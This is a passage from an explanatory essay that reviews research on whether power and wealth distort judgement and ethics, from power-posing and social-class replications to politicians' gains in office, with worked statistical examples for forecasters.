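An even split cuts the error to £7.1m. Giving the adviser's estimate a weight of 0.3 cuts it to £7.6m and a weight of 0.1 cuts it only to £9.1m, so a manager who nearly ignores the adviser loses most of the benefit.

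Giving advice little weight is sometimes right, though. If the manager's own typical error is £5m and the adviser's is £10m, the best weight for the adviser's estimate is 0.2. People in high positions often know more than their advisers, which makes the survey of professionals hard to interpret. The experiments are better evidence because the researchers assigned power without regard to knowledge.

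Other teams have reported the same tendency with their own designs. That offers some reassurance, but less than an exact repeat with a large sample and a plan fixed in advance, because researchers who choose a new design each time can more easily leave out the ones that didn't work. This distortion still seems the most believable of the four, because it appeared among real colleagues as well as in the laboratory, and co-workers rather than the powerful people themselves judged who listened.

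### Other people's point of view

In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues published a test of perspective-taking. Participants recalled either having power over someone or being in someone's power, then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Some drew it so that they could read it themselves, which made it backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign of ignoring the other person's viewpoint, and it was more common among those who had recalled having power.

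Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the task in person and tested a modified version online with American and British people. The results leaned in the predicted direction only in the American online sample. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.55 to 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the result is compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

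A much larger replication, run at about 20 sites and online, gave more conclusive evidence on whether recalling a powerful moment makes people worse at taking someone else's perspective. The original experiment found an effect of 0.77 standard deviations (interval 0.12 to 1.41). The replication, with 2,969 participants, found 0.03 (interval -0.04 to 0.11), so any effect is too small to matter.

That leaves open whether ten years in office do so. A minister whose staff adapt to her moods has little need to work out what they are thinking, and might get out of practice. This is plausible, but the forehead experiments aren't evidence for it.

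### More risk, and power posing

People take more risks when they think they can influence the outcome. In an experiment described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008), participants could choose whether to roll a die themselves. Everyone in the high-power group chose to, compared with 58 per cent of the low-power group. Rolling the die themselves didn't change their odds or do them any harm, so the result shows a preference for control rather than a harmful mistake.

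The effect of power on risk-taking seems to depend on whether the power is legitimate. In a set of experiments that began with 152 Dutch students, power made people more willing to take risks when they had gained it fairly. When the power was illegitimate, the powerless were at least as ready to act as the powerful. If this holds outside the laboratory, a leader who won a fair election might take more risks than one who cheated. But the one who cheated has other reasons to take risks, since losing office may mean prison.

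The most famous claim about feeling powerful and taking risks concerned posture. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had 42 people hold either expansive or hunched poses. They reported that the expansive poses made people feel more powerful, take more risks with money, and have more testosterone and less of the stress hormone cortisol. According to *Power Posing* (Joe and Uri, 2015), a TED talk based on this work had 25 million views by May 2015.

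Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tried a similar experiment with 200 people, and kept the experimenter from knowing who had held which pose. People in expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but the poses had no detectable effect on their hormones or behaviour. FORRT's *Power Posing*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts, of which two failed and one had mixed results. In one of the failures, posture didn't affect a gambling decision, and an expansive pose made people feel less powerful.

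The effects on hormones and risk-taking mostly failed to replicate, while the effect on feelings partly held up. In *State of the science*, Cuddy defends the research, citing six major meta-analyses and reviews and later experiments with nearly ten thousand people. But finding that a commanding pose changes how people feel doesn't show that it makes them take more risks. Participants told to stand that way can also guess how they are supposed to feel.

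Even the surviving result, that people in expansive poses feel more powerful than people in hunched ones, is ambiguous. Perhaps the expansive poses did nothing and hunching made people feel less powerful.

### Compared with whom?

The same doubt applies to most of the research on power. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) examined 399 studies from 153 articles. Of these, 257 (64 per cent) compared a high-power group with a low-power group without a neutral group, and only 68 had all three. Among the studies without a neutral group whose conclusions could be classified, researchers credited the result to high power in just over half and to low power in about 6 per cent.

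Suppose that a high-power group is 0.6 standard deviations more confident than a low-power group. If a neutral group falls halfway between them, power raised confidence by 0.3. If it matches the high-power group, power had no effect, and the whole gap arose because feeling powerless makes people doubt themselves. Körner and colleagues' first experiment, for instance, compared the powerful person with somebody who urgently needed a room. A forecaster comparing a chief executive with an ordinary person should therefore use only part of a published gap, and studies without a neutral group don't show how large that part is.

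Leaving out a neutral group can also hide an effect. Schaerer and colleagues ran two experiments that included one. People with low power took less action than people with high power, as the theory predicts, but the two groups treated others as tools to the same extent. Schaerer and colleagues suggest that any unequal relationship makes both sides think about what they can get out of it, so bosses and subordinates can behave like each other but differently from equals. This may matter for some of the null results on selfishness. For example, Scholl and colleagues found that managers shared information about as readily as subordinates, but could not tell whether both would have shared more with an equal.

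The comparison problem also weakens the best case that power often improves thinking, which Yin and Smith (2020) make in *Power and cognitive functioning*. They cite experiments in which high-power people ignored distractions better, held information in mind more accurately, came up with more creative answers and adapted more easily to new goals. They think this happens because powerful people think more abstractly, focusing on what matters and leaving out the detail.

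Many of those findings compare the powerful with the powerless, and Yin and Smith often describe them as deficits in people with low power. One could just as naturally conclude that being at someone else's mercy is distracting. The link with abstract thinking may be fragile too. In Körner and colleagues' second experiment, the two groups that felt so different scored practically the same on a test of abstract thinking, 14.46 and 14.25 out of 25.

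Yin and Smith are still right that a powerful person isn't necessarily a lazy thinker. They argue that powerful people focus hard on whatever serves their goals and give little attention to the rest. That would explain how a leader can be brilliant about strategy and oblivious to the people it affects. If so, a forecaster should expect poor judgement mainly on matters the leader considers unimportant. Yin and Smith also caution that in real workplaces bosses have more to deal with, which may use up any mental advantage, and that groups of powerful people often work badly together because they compete over who is in charge.

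### What leaders get to hear

Outside the laboratory it's much harder to tell whether the leader or the leader's surroundings caused a mistake. Körner and colleagues begin their paper with Jair Bolsonaro, who as president of Brazil called the coronavirus a flu in 2020 and, in their account, did little to protect the country. They suggest that he may have been very confident of his understanding. But he could have been just as confident before he took office, or he could have seen a political advantage in playing down the disease, and his response fits all three explanations.

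Psych Safety describes a study of US Supreme Court opinions in which justices writing for a minority weighed more considerations, and the relations between them, than justices writing for a unanimous court. Keltner and colleagues read this as an effect of power. But unanimous cases are often simpler, and a judge who has lost the vote has more reason to argue carefully. The same justices write both kinds of opinion, so the difference can't show that high office has permanently made anyone's reasoning worse.

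Wei and Jiao's data included chief executives' power as one kind of actual power. Position by itself explained rather little. If being a chief executive makes people bolder, it seems to do so mainly by making them feel powerful, and much of that feeling depends on how other people treat them.

The strongest correlation Wei and Jiao found was between having less power and being more silent, withdrawn and compliant. Sabey told W. P. Carey School of Business that roles with little power can lead to anxiety and silence. Advisers and others who report to a leader have less power than the leader, so leaders should expect them to hold back some bad news.

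A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 30 per cent of a leader's projects are in serious trouble. Candid advisers would report the trouble nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm. If the leader hears nothing, the chance that the project is in trouble is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4 per cent

Now suppose the advisers are afraid and report trouble only three times out of ten. When they report nothing, there is still a 23 per cent chance of trouble. A leader who still thinks the advisers are candid will put the chance at 4 per cent, and will be badly overconfident despite reasoning correctly.

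Asking more people helps only if they decide separately whether to speak. If five frightened advisers decided separately, silence from all of them would lower the chance of trouble to about 7 per cent. If they all copy the chief of staff, the chance stays at 23 per cent, however many advisers there are.

A silent adviser hides a fact about the project, but a flatterer gives the leader false evidence about his own ability, which affects every later decision. A leader who has been praised for ten bad guesses has good reason, given what he has been told, to trust his eleventh. He may also promote the flatterers, and then the problem will grow with time in office even if his character never changes.

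Filtered information is more like a loss of checks than a change in the leader, because it depends partly on what other people dare to say. The problem should therefore mostly disappear when the leader moves to a job where colleagues can speak freely. If the leader has learned to believe in their own brilliance, that belief may last longer.

### Bad judgement and bad motives

A minister might promise a new railway by 2030 for £10bn. If power has spoiled his motives, he is likely to fail by giving the contract to a friend's company. If it has spoiled his judgement, he is more likely to award the contract honestly but deliver the railway in 2036 at twice the price. So even someone with good reason to trust his sincerity should doubt the 2030 date.

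The two also respond differently to punishment. The restaurant manager weighed the money against her conscience and the chance of being caught, but people act on what they believe that chance to be. If power has made her think it is one in ten when it is still one half, the prospect of being caught will deter her less, and she will take the £350 she would otherwise have left alone.

A leader who is merely mistaken expects to succeed, so he expects no punishment. Penalties can make him check his facts, but they do little good if he is already certain. Someone who can question the plan before he carries it out is more useful.

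Forecasters often reason that a powerful person won't do something because it would plainly damage his own interests. That argument is fair for a selfish leader who sees his situation clearly, but much weaker for one who is overconfident or badly informed, since he may damage his own interests along with everyone else's. Before relying on it, a forecaster should find out who brings the leader bad news and how he treated the last person who did.

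## Does wealth make people less ethical?

Rich people depend less on others and can more easily pay for the consequences if they behave badly. Powerful people have much the same freedom, so wealth might affect conduct as power does. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known tests of this idea. It reported seven studies in which people of higher social class behaved worse than others, or said that they would. The research team included Dacher Keltner, who helped to devise the approach-inhibition theory of power.

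### The Berkeley studies

Two of the studies took place on roads in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hidden observers rated each car's status from 1 to 5 by its make, age and appearance. At a junction with four stop signs, 12 per cent of drivers cut in before their turn. When a member of the team stepped forward at a pedestrian crossing, 35 per cent of approaching drivers failed to stop. Each extra point of status raised the odds of driving past the pedestrian by nearly half.

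The other five studies used students or adults recruited online, who mostly reported their class by placing themselves on a ten-rung ladder. The last column gives the p-value, the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if class made no difference.

| People | Behaviour | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 274 drivers | Cutting in at the junction | below 0.05 |
| 152 drivers | Not stopping for the pedestrian | below 0.05 |
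| 105 students | Saying they would take or keep things they had no right to | below 0.04 |
| 129 students | Taking sweets meant for children | below 0.01 |
| 108 adults | Hiding from a job candidate that the job would soon end (imagined) | below 0.02 |
| 195 adults | Overstating a dice total to improve their chance of a prize | below 0.05 |
| 90 adults | Saying they would steal, take bribes or overcharge at work | below 0.05 |

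The sweets study was the only one that randomly assigned people to feel higher or lower in class, by having students compare themselves with either the poorest or the richest people in the country. Those who compared themselves with the poorest took 1.17 sweets on average, against 0.60 for those who compared themselves with the richest. But the experimenter had told all the students that they could take some, so taking them was a very minor wrong. The study also had no neutral group, so perhaps comparison with the rich made students more restrained.

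Piff and colleagues attributed much of the difference to attitudes toward greed, since higher-class participants were more willing to call greed justified. In the last study, lower-class participants who had first listed three benefits of greed were as willing to misbehave at work as higher-class ones. The researchers took this to suggest that the classes differ more in their habits than in their capacity for unethical behavior.

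### Seven successes out of seven

The psychologist Gregory Francis thought these results were too good to be true. Discover's *Rich People May Not Be So Unethical* explains that the samples were small and the effects modest, so each study had only about a 50 to 88 per cent chance of detecting the effect even if it was real. Multiplying these chances gives about a 2 per cent chance that all seven studies would succeed. Francis suspected that the team had left out failed studies or run the studies in a way that made significant results too easy to get.

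Piff and colleagues replied that they had run no other experiments and had found nothing wrong when they checked their procedures. They also criticised Francis's assumptions. This criticism had some merit, because his method estimates each study's chance of success from that study's own result, which is unreliable when the study is small.

The p-values are suspicious for a related reason. When studies have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, about three in four of their significant results should have p-values below 0.01, but only one of these seven did. The effect could still be real but exaggerated, and the best way to find out was to repeat the studies with more people.

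### Repeating the studies

Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both traffic studies and registered their plan in advance. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), they went back to Berkeley, crossed the road 394 times and watched 683 cars at a junction, about 2.5 times the original numbers. Drivers of expensive cars stopped for pedestrians as often as other drivers did, and cut in no more often. Members of the team had already failed to reproduce the original result in Maastricht, Aachen and Rotterdam. Paul Smeets said that the original team could not supply crucial design documents, apparently because they had lost them. The missing documents make it harder to find out why the results differed, but they aren't evidence of misconduct.

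*The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (Greitemeyer, 2023) reports an Austrian attempt to replicate the original study. Among 374 drivers at a marked crossing, each point of car status raised the log odds of not stopping by 0.09, compared with 0.39 in the original. The 95 per cent interval, about -0.2 to 0.4, just includes the original estimate, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of that size. At an unmarked crossing, where stopping was only a courtesy, status made practically no difference among 365 drivers. Greitemeyer also lists three studies by other teams that found worse conduct among higher-class people. The Berkeley replication deserves more weight than any of these, since it used the original place and method with many more cars.

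Even a solid link between expensive cars and bad driving would be weak evidence that wealth makes people less ethical. People with modest incomes sometimes buy expensive cars because others will see them, and aggressive people might be drawn both to expensive cars and to cutting in.

The laboratory results have fared no better. Jung and colleagues cite direct replications that found no effect for either the job negotiation or the workplace study. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* also included the negotiation in a survey of 33,536 people. In the United States, France and India, higher-class people were slightly less willing to deceive the candidate (correlations of -0.03, -0.03 and -0.12), and in Switzerland there was no clear difference.

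The same survey found that higher-class people felt more entitled to special treatment in every country except Switzerland, with a correlation of 0.25 in the United States. So part of the original theory seems to hold, but this sense of entitlement didn't make them more dishonest in the negotiation. The negotiation was imaginary, though, and people had to admit that they would lie.

*Reproducibility and Robustness Replicability of Gsottbauer et al. (2022)* (Akhtar and Ye, 2023) checked two surveys in which a German team tested more than 11,000 participants' honesty with real money. Each person silently chose a letter, saw the computer draw one, and then reported their choice. A match paid €20, and the further apart the two letters were, the less they paid. Nobody could check any one person's answer, but honest players would have earned €10 on average, so a higher group average revealed cheating.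 Before playing, participants answered questions about the lives of the rich or of the poor, which changed how high or low in society they felt.

In the first survey, every group earned more than expected if everyone had been honest, except high earners who had been thinking about the rich. The second survey found no significant differences between people of high and low status. Akhtar and Ye found some small coding and rounding errors, but the conclusions held. The German team counted anyone with more than €2,000 a month after tax, about the German median, as rich. Their experiments therefore show that the better-off half of Germany cheats no more than the other half, but they provide little evidence about millionaires.

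### Giving and helping

An earlier paper by Piff's group reported that lower-class people were more generous. FORRT's *Having less, giving more* records two large replications, again with plans registered in advance, and neither found the effect.

Poorer donors often give away a larger share of their income than richer donors, but this is misleading as evidence that poorer people are more generous, because it leaves out people who give nothing. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) explains the problem using American figures in which donors in the lowest income groups gave 4.3 per cent of their income and donors in the highest gave 2.1 per cent. Those figures exclude households that gave nothing, and poor households are more likely to give nothing. If 20 in 100 poor households donated and 70 in 100 rich ones did, rich households would give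 the larger share on average, at 1.47 per cent of income compared with 0.86 per cent for poor households.

Korndörfer and colleagues ran eight analyses of large, representative surveys, each with 1,421 to 37,136 people. Higher-class people were more likely to donate, gave a larger share of their income, volunteered more and helped more in everyday situations. They were also more trusting and more trustworthy in a trust game with real strangers. Most of this evidence is self-reported, and better-educated people may be better at remembering good deeds or at making them up.

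A field experiment avoids that problem. In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) identified rich and poor homes from house prices and rents, chose some at random, and delivered envelopes there that were addressed to somebody else. The residents didn't know anyone was studying them. Better-off households were more likely to send the letters on.

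*Social class and prosociality* (Wu, Luan and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,106 results from 471 studies, covering more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. People of higher class helped, shared or gave slightly more, with a correlation of 0.065 (95 per cent interval 0.055 to 0.075). If class and helpfulness both follow bell curves, about 52 per cent of people of above-average class are more helpful than average, compared with 48 per cent of the rest. The correlation is too small to be useful for predicting what any one rich person will do, but it is in the opposite direction from the Berkeley studies.

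The correlation between social class and helping others was 0.079 for acts that required a sacrifice and 0.039 for intentions alone. In *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (2025), Wu and colleagues say they think people of all classes want to help about equally, but richer people can more easily afford to. They also found a correlation of 0.065 when others could see the act and only 0.016 when they couldn't. This could mean that rich people care more about their reputation, but since being watched tends to improve most people's conduct, it would have to improve rich people's conduct more. The evidence on this is limited because, as Wu and colleagues point out, only a few studies address it. An experiment in the four-country survey compared public and private giving and found no sign that the difference mattered more to higher-class people.

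### Cheques and favours

Results vary a lot around the average, and *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, 2026) offers an explanation for some of the variation. Working-class people often rely on relatives and neighbours for childcare or repairs that richer people would pay for, so they come to see themselves as connected to others and feel a stronger duty to help someone in front of them. But helping often costs money, and they have less of it. Being richer should therefore make people more likely to give money and less likely to help in person.

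Stark and colleagues tested this on 245 of the studies that Wu's team had collected, covering 679,721 people. As they predicted, the link between class and helping was more positive when helping cost money, and less positive when the helper dealt directly with the person in need. This comparison alone is weak evidence about the cause, because studies of donations differ from studies of face-to-face help in many other ways. Stark and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with 958 people, varying how much participants had to give and whether they depended on the person they could help. They conclude that both money and mutual dependence matter. But depending on a stranger for a few minutes in an experiment is a poor substitute for growing up among neighbours who rely on each other.

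If they are right, large donations are poor evidence of how a rich person treats employees or neighbours. Likewise, a rich person who is cold to a waiter may still give a great deal away.

### What a windfall does

All of these comparisons are between people who are already richer and people who are already poorer, so they can't show what gaining money does to someone. Reliable, considerate people may find it easier to keep good jobs, and so end up richer. If money also made people a little more selfish, the two effects could cancel out, and surveys would find almost no link between wealth and ethics.

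Social class also involves more than money. *Social Class and (Un)Ethical Behavior* (Trautmann, van de Kuilen and Zeckhauser, 2013) separated six measures of status in a large Dutch panel. People with degrees or professional jobs volunteered more than others, but volunteering didn't differ significantly with income or financial assets. So some of the good conduct that surveys find among the upper classes may come from education and have little to do with money.

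Lotteries offer a better test, because chance decides which of the people who bought similar tickets becomes rich. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023), in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, matched players in four Swedish lotteries to records of criminal convictions. People with low incomes are convicted more often, in Sweden as elsewhere. If lack of money were the main reason, winners should have had fewer convictions afterwards. Instead, the estimated effect of winning was a slight increase, too small to distinguish from zero, and the data ruled out a reduction even one-fifth as large as the gap between richer and poorer people would suggest.

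That is good evidence that money alone doesn't make people much more or less likely to commit crimes. But convictions don't measure meanness, arrogance or dishonesty that stays within the law, and few winners became rich enough to hire lobbyists.

Money does seem to change some opinions. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (2014), followed British lottery winners over time. After winning, people were more likely to switch their support to the right and became less egalitarian, and larger wins had larger effects. Trautmann and colleagues found a matching pattern in the Netherlands, where each of six kinds of status was associated with less support for redistribution. Opposing redistribution isn't unethical, and there can be good reasons for it. But the lottery winners had learned nothing new about whether redistribution was fair,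 so their new opinions probably owe something to self-interest. The lottery study is some of the better evidence that money changes people's judgement, as opposed to effects of selection or opportunity, and the winners probably didn't notice the change.

### The very rich

Ordinary surveys include hardly any very rich people, but Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015), in *Giving Behavior of Millionaires*, recruited people with at least €1 million in the bank. In one game, these participants shared money with a poorer person who had no say. In another, the poorer person could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The participants gave more when the other person had no say, whereas people who behave well only when others can retaliate would have given less. The millionaires also gave more than participants in earlier studies usually had.

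But the stakes were trivial for the millionaires, and those who agree to take part in research may be unusually public-spirited. Large gifts can also be a small sacrifice for the giver. Piff and colleagues mention the philanthropy of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, which has benefited many people, as an exception to their findings. Still, someone with £1 billion who gives away £10 million has given the same share of their wealth as someone with £50,000 who gives £500, and feels the loss much less.

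Evidence from tax records, where real money is at stake, is less favourable to the rich. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman matched leaked customer lists from offshore financial firms to Scandinavian wealth records. They estimated that the richest 0.01 per cent of households evaded about 25 per cent of the tax they owed. Random audits, which rarely uncover offshore accounts, found evasion below 5 per cent at every level of wealth.

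The very rich have more opportunity to evade tax, so this shouldn't be read as a measure of greed. An employee whose firm reports her salary to the tax office can't hide it, and a Swiss bank won't open a secret account for savings of £3,000. Trautmann and colleagues make the same point about tax shelters, which are no use to someone with no money to hide and no accountant. In terms of the restaurant manager's threshold, a very rich family has much more to gain and, with a secret account, a smaller chance of being caught. Some people who have always paid their taxes would evade them in that position. The 25 per cent is also an average over families that hide nothing and families that hide a great deal.

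Having more money than one's neighbours doesn't seem to make people noticeably crueller or more dishonest, so being well off is not a good reason to forecast worse conduct from someone. But a correlation of 0.065 among people on middling incomes is not a safe guide to the conduct of a billionaire with a hundred thousand times their wealth. Forecasts about billionaires can safely allow for the effect of opportunity, because the amount a person can gain or hide keeps growing with their fortune.

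Billionaires usually have power as well as wealth. They can close a factory, buy a newspaper or fund a candidate, and thousands of people may depend on their goodwill. Surveys of income barely measure this power. The closest measure in Trautmann's data was whether people supervised staff. Supervisors volunteered about as much as anyone else, but running an office of six isn't much like owning a company of 60,000. A billionaire who lives quietly on inherited shares is closer to a lottery winner than to a ruler, so the evidence on wealth is a fair guide to that person. The studies of leaders are more relevant to one who runs a company. For one who grew rich through public office, the main question is what the office allowed them to take.

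## Do politicians enrich themselves once in office?

Many politicians leave office richer than they entered it, but that alone doesn't show that office made them richer, because people who run for office are often good at making money anyway. Querubin and Snyder (2011), in *The Control of Politicians in Normal Times and Times of Crisis*, found that candidates for the US House of Representatives in the mid-nineteenth century were typically among the richest 1 per cent of Americans. Comparing politicians with ordinary citizens could also understate the gains from office, for example if a successful lawyer gives up a large income to sit in a legislature. The better studies therefore compare winners with people who ran and lost, ideally in close elections.

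### Winners and runners-up in India and Brazil

In India every candidate must publicly disclose their assets. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) used these disclosures to follow state politicians, and found that winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than those of runners-up. The gap remained when the comparison was limited to close elections. At 4 points a year, a winner who started with the same assets as the runner-up would be roughly a fifth richer after a five-year term.

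The gap was larger for ministers and in more corrupt states, which is why Fisman and colleagues think politicians were using their positions to extract money. Higher salaries wouldn't easily explain why the gap depends on how corrupt the state is. The comparison with ministers is weaker evidence, because ministers aren't chosen at random and party leaders may promote people who already know how to raise money.

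Candidates disclose their assets when they stand, so the growth in their assets can be measured only if they stand at least twice. The figures therefore omit winners whose parties dropped them for stealing too openly, which would make the estimate too low, and losers who left politics and made a fortune in business, which would make it too high. Cash bribes and houses registered to a cousin probably don't appear in the disclosures.

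Brazil has similar disclosures, and Bastos (2025) used them in *The Private Gains from Political Office* to study 10,212 candidates for mayor between 2008 and 2024. A typical mayor controls about $25 million in federal transfers over a four-year term and often has a personal say in hiring and contracts. Even so, the wealth of narrow winners and narrow losers grew at almost the same rate, around 11 per cent a year. When Bastos compared winners only with the runner-up from the same town, mayors' wealth grew somewhat faster, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of six versions of the analysis.

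The results changed when he split the towns by how closely people watched the mayor. These are the yearly growth rates from the first version of each comparison.

| Type of town | Mayor's wealth | Runner-up's wealth | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak local institutions | 10.7% | 3.2% | 7.5 |
| Strong local institutions | 7.0% | 10.6% | -3.6 |
| No local radio station | 12.2% | 6.1% | 6.1 |
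| Local radio station | 3.2% | 5.5% | -2.3 |

Bastos concludes that mayors enrich themselves where oversight is poor, but the first two rows support this less clearly than they seem to. Mayors' wealth grew only a little more in badly run towns than in well-run ones. The gap between mayors and runners-up was wider in badly run towns mostly because the runners-up's wealth hardly grew there. Perhaps losing hurts a candidate's finances in a place where the mayor decides who gets contracts. That would make office valuable even if mayors weren't looting.

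The split by radio station is better evidence of enrichment, because runners-up did about equally well in both kinds of town and mayors did much better where there was no station. But towns without a station probably differ in other ways, such as being smaller or poorer. The estimates are also unstable. In towns with strong institutions, one version of the analysis has mayors' wealth growing 14.5 points a year more slowly than runners-up's, which is hard to believe and suggests a lot of noise.

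All of these mayors were in their first term and running for a second, since that is when the second disclosure happens. They still needed votes, so Bastos thinks his figures are probably closer to a minimum.

Gaining money in office needn't involve corruption. Finnish members of parliament gained about €20,000 a year at first, according to Kotakorpi, Poutvaara and Terviö in *Returns to Office in National and Local Politics*. Most of that came while they were in office, and it fits an ordinary parliamentary salary. Finnish councillors gained about €1,000 a year. In Sweden, local politicians who barely won a seat earned no more than those who barely missed one, either soon afterwards or in the long run, according to *Is It Worth It?* (2018).

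### Congressmen in the Civil War

Querubin and Snyder used the US censuses of 1850, 1860 and 1870, which asked people how much they owned, and found the entries for most candidates for the House. They compared men who narrowly won their first race with men who narrowly lost it, using races in which the candidate got between 47 and 53 per cent of the vote. They left out the slave states, where the census had counted enslaved people as wealth until emancipation.

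Winning a seat brought no detectable gain in the 1850s, the late 1860s or the 1870s. (The 1880 census didn't ask about wealth, so for the 1870s they counted live-in servants instead.) But men who won narrowly and served between 1861 and 1866 accumulated about 40 per cent more wealth over the decade than the losers. The median figures show the pattern without any statistical modelling:

| Candidates in close first races | Median wealth in 1860 | Median wealth in 1870 |
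|---|---|---|
| Won and served in the war years | $22,000 | $55,000 |
| Lost in the war years | $22,000 | $39,000 |
| Won and served in the decade's other years | $16,500 | $30,000 |
| Lost in the decade's other years | $14,000 | $35,000 |

These are medians, so the typical wartime winner did well, and a few very corrupt congressmen can't explain the gap. Official pay can't explain it either, because congressmen earned $3,000 a year for most of the period and had to keep a second home in Washington.

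The Civil War raised federal spending from about $60 million a year to almost $1,200 million. Local newspapers reported less on corruption, presumably because they were covering the war. Gains in wealth were largest among congressmen from states with big military suppliers and among members of the committees that approved most of the military spending. Querubin and Snyder think that congressmen steered contracts towards firms they had an interest in, or collected fees from contractors for favourable treatment.

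An official who takes bribes may not declare the money to the census. Querubin and Snyder checked this with a scandal in Wisconsin, where a railway company spent more than $800,000 on bribes in the 1850s and an inquiry published the amount each official received. Officials who received $10,000 more in bribes declared about $10,000 more wealth in 1860. So bribes on that scale show up in census wealth, at least when officials still have the money a few years later.

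Historians have described both the 1850s and the presidency of Ulysses Grant as exceptionally corrupt, so the lack of gains in those periods is surprising. Querubin and Snyder suggest that the famous scandals were isolated. Another possibility is that losing candidates, who were also rich and well connected, profited from corruption about as much as congressmen did. A close-election comparison would miss those profits because it measures only what the seat itself adds.

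### Stock trades in Congress

Members of Congress are allowed to trade shares in companies that their votes affect. *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) compares members who became leaders, meaning the Speaker, the floor leaders, the whips and the heads of the party caucuses, with ordinary members of the same party, chamber and sex, and of similar age and length of service. Before promotion, future leaders invested as poorly as their peers, and both groups on average did worse than simple market benchmarks. After promotion, the leaders beat their peers by 47 percentage points a year.

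Congressional leaders seem to profit from their position in two ways, according to Wei and Zhou's *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*. The first is political, since leaders know what Congress is about to do and have a large say in it. Their trades did better when their party controlled their chamber, while control of the White House mattered much less. Companies whose shares they sold were more likely to face investigations or hearings in the following months. Companies whose shares they bought went on to win more federal contracts, including more that were awarded without competition, and the leader's party became more likely to vote for bills that helped those companies.

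The second way is through contacts with companies. Leaders did especially well with shares in firms that had donated to their campaigns or were based in their home states. Their trades predicted news that executives would know in advance, such as a rise in dividends, but not surprises such as lawsuits. It looks as if executives passed information to leaders who could help them.

Wei and Zhou don't claim to have proved insider trading. According to *The Congressional Stock Portfolio*, Dinerstein's summary for the American Council on Science and Health, they accept that leaders might gain an advantage just from knowing which laws are coming. But that wouldn't easily explain the extra contracts or the dividend announcements.

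The main weakness is the small sample. Of the 47 people who held leadership posts between 1995 and 2021, only 20 traded both before and after promotion. Several lucky investments could therefore move the average a long way, and the estimate of 47 points a year is so large that it probably overstates the true advantage. It is also a return on trades rather than on everything the leaders own, so someone who traded a small part of their savings would have gained much less overall. Leaders also aren't chosen at random. Party colleagues may choose people whose business contacts are about to become more valuable anyway, though the leaders' equally bad record before promotion makes it unlikely that they were simply better investors.

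Most members of Congress seem to have no advantage in trading stocks. *Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) examined the trades of every member and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023, and found that their portfolios matched the market at best. Members mostly bought what financial professionals were recommending, when small investors on social media were optimistic, and their trades did not predict price changes. *Capitol Losses* (Eggers and Hainmueller) had reached a similar conclusion for 1985 to 2001 and 2004 to 2008, after two widely cited studies claimed that members of both chambers had unusually good timing.

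These results don't really conflict with the one on leaders. Congress has 535 voting members and about 12 leadership posts. If all 12 leaders beat their colleagues by 47 points, and everybody traded equally, the average for Congress would rise by

12 × 47 / 535 ≈ 1 percentage point

An advantage that small would be almost impossible to detect amid the normal swings in share prices. Wei and Zhou also agree that ordinary members invest badly. There would be a real conflict if a study looked only at leaders' trades since 2012 and found no advantage. That would also matter for forecasting, because it would suggest that the advantage has faded since Congress began requiring members to disclose trades promptly.

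Some independent evidence supports the idea that a good average can hide a few bad cases. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, a study by researchers at Boston College, used differences in how politicians disclose their trades to identify a suspicious group, which consistently traded more profitably than its peers.

### One more term for Italian mayors

Politicians can also cost the public money without getting visibly richer. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci studied auctions that Italian towns held for public works between 2000 and 2005. The town's engineer sets a maximum price for a job such as resurfacing a road, and firms bid by offering a percentage discount. When fewer firms bid or the discount is smaller, the town tends to pay more.

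Their first comparison was between towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won another term and towns where the mayor narrowly lost to a newcomer. The second used a reform of March 1993, which limited mayors to two terms but didn't count terms already served. Mayors first elected just before the reform could therefore serve one term more than those elected just after it. These are the effects of one additional term:

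| Outcome | Close elections | 1993 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | -11.48% | -16.7% |
| Winning discount | -5.7% | -9.9% |
| Chance that a local firm wins | +5% | No clear effect |
| Largest share of contracts won by one firm | +25.6% | +36.7% |

The result is fairly convincing because the two methods rest on different assumptions and mostly agree. The cost was modest, at about €3,426 per contract, or 0.6 per cent of the average €540,000 job. Public works also finished about a month later for each extra term the mayor had served.

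The longer delays count against the idea that experienced mayors pay more on purpose, to get firms that do better work. So does the fact that towns with longer-serving mayors also paid more for standard goods and services, where quality varies less. Coviello and Gagliarducci think the most likely explanation is collusion between mayors and local firms, but they say they have no direct evidence of misconduct. There are also more innocent possibilities, such as outside firms no longer bidding in a town once they notice that the same local builder keeps winning.

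Losing the fear of voters doesn't explain it either. In simple comparisons, mayors who couldn't stand again attracted about 10 per cent more bidders than those who could, perhaps because many of the mayors who couldn't went on to other elected posts and wanted to protect their reputations.

### Did office change them?

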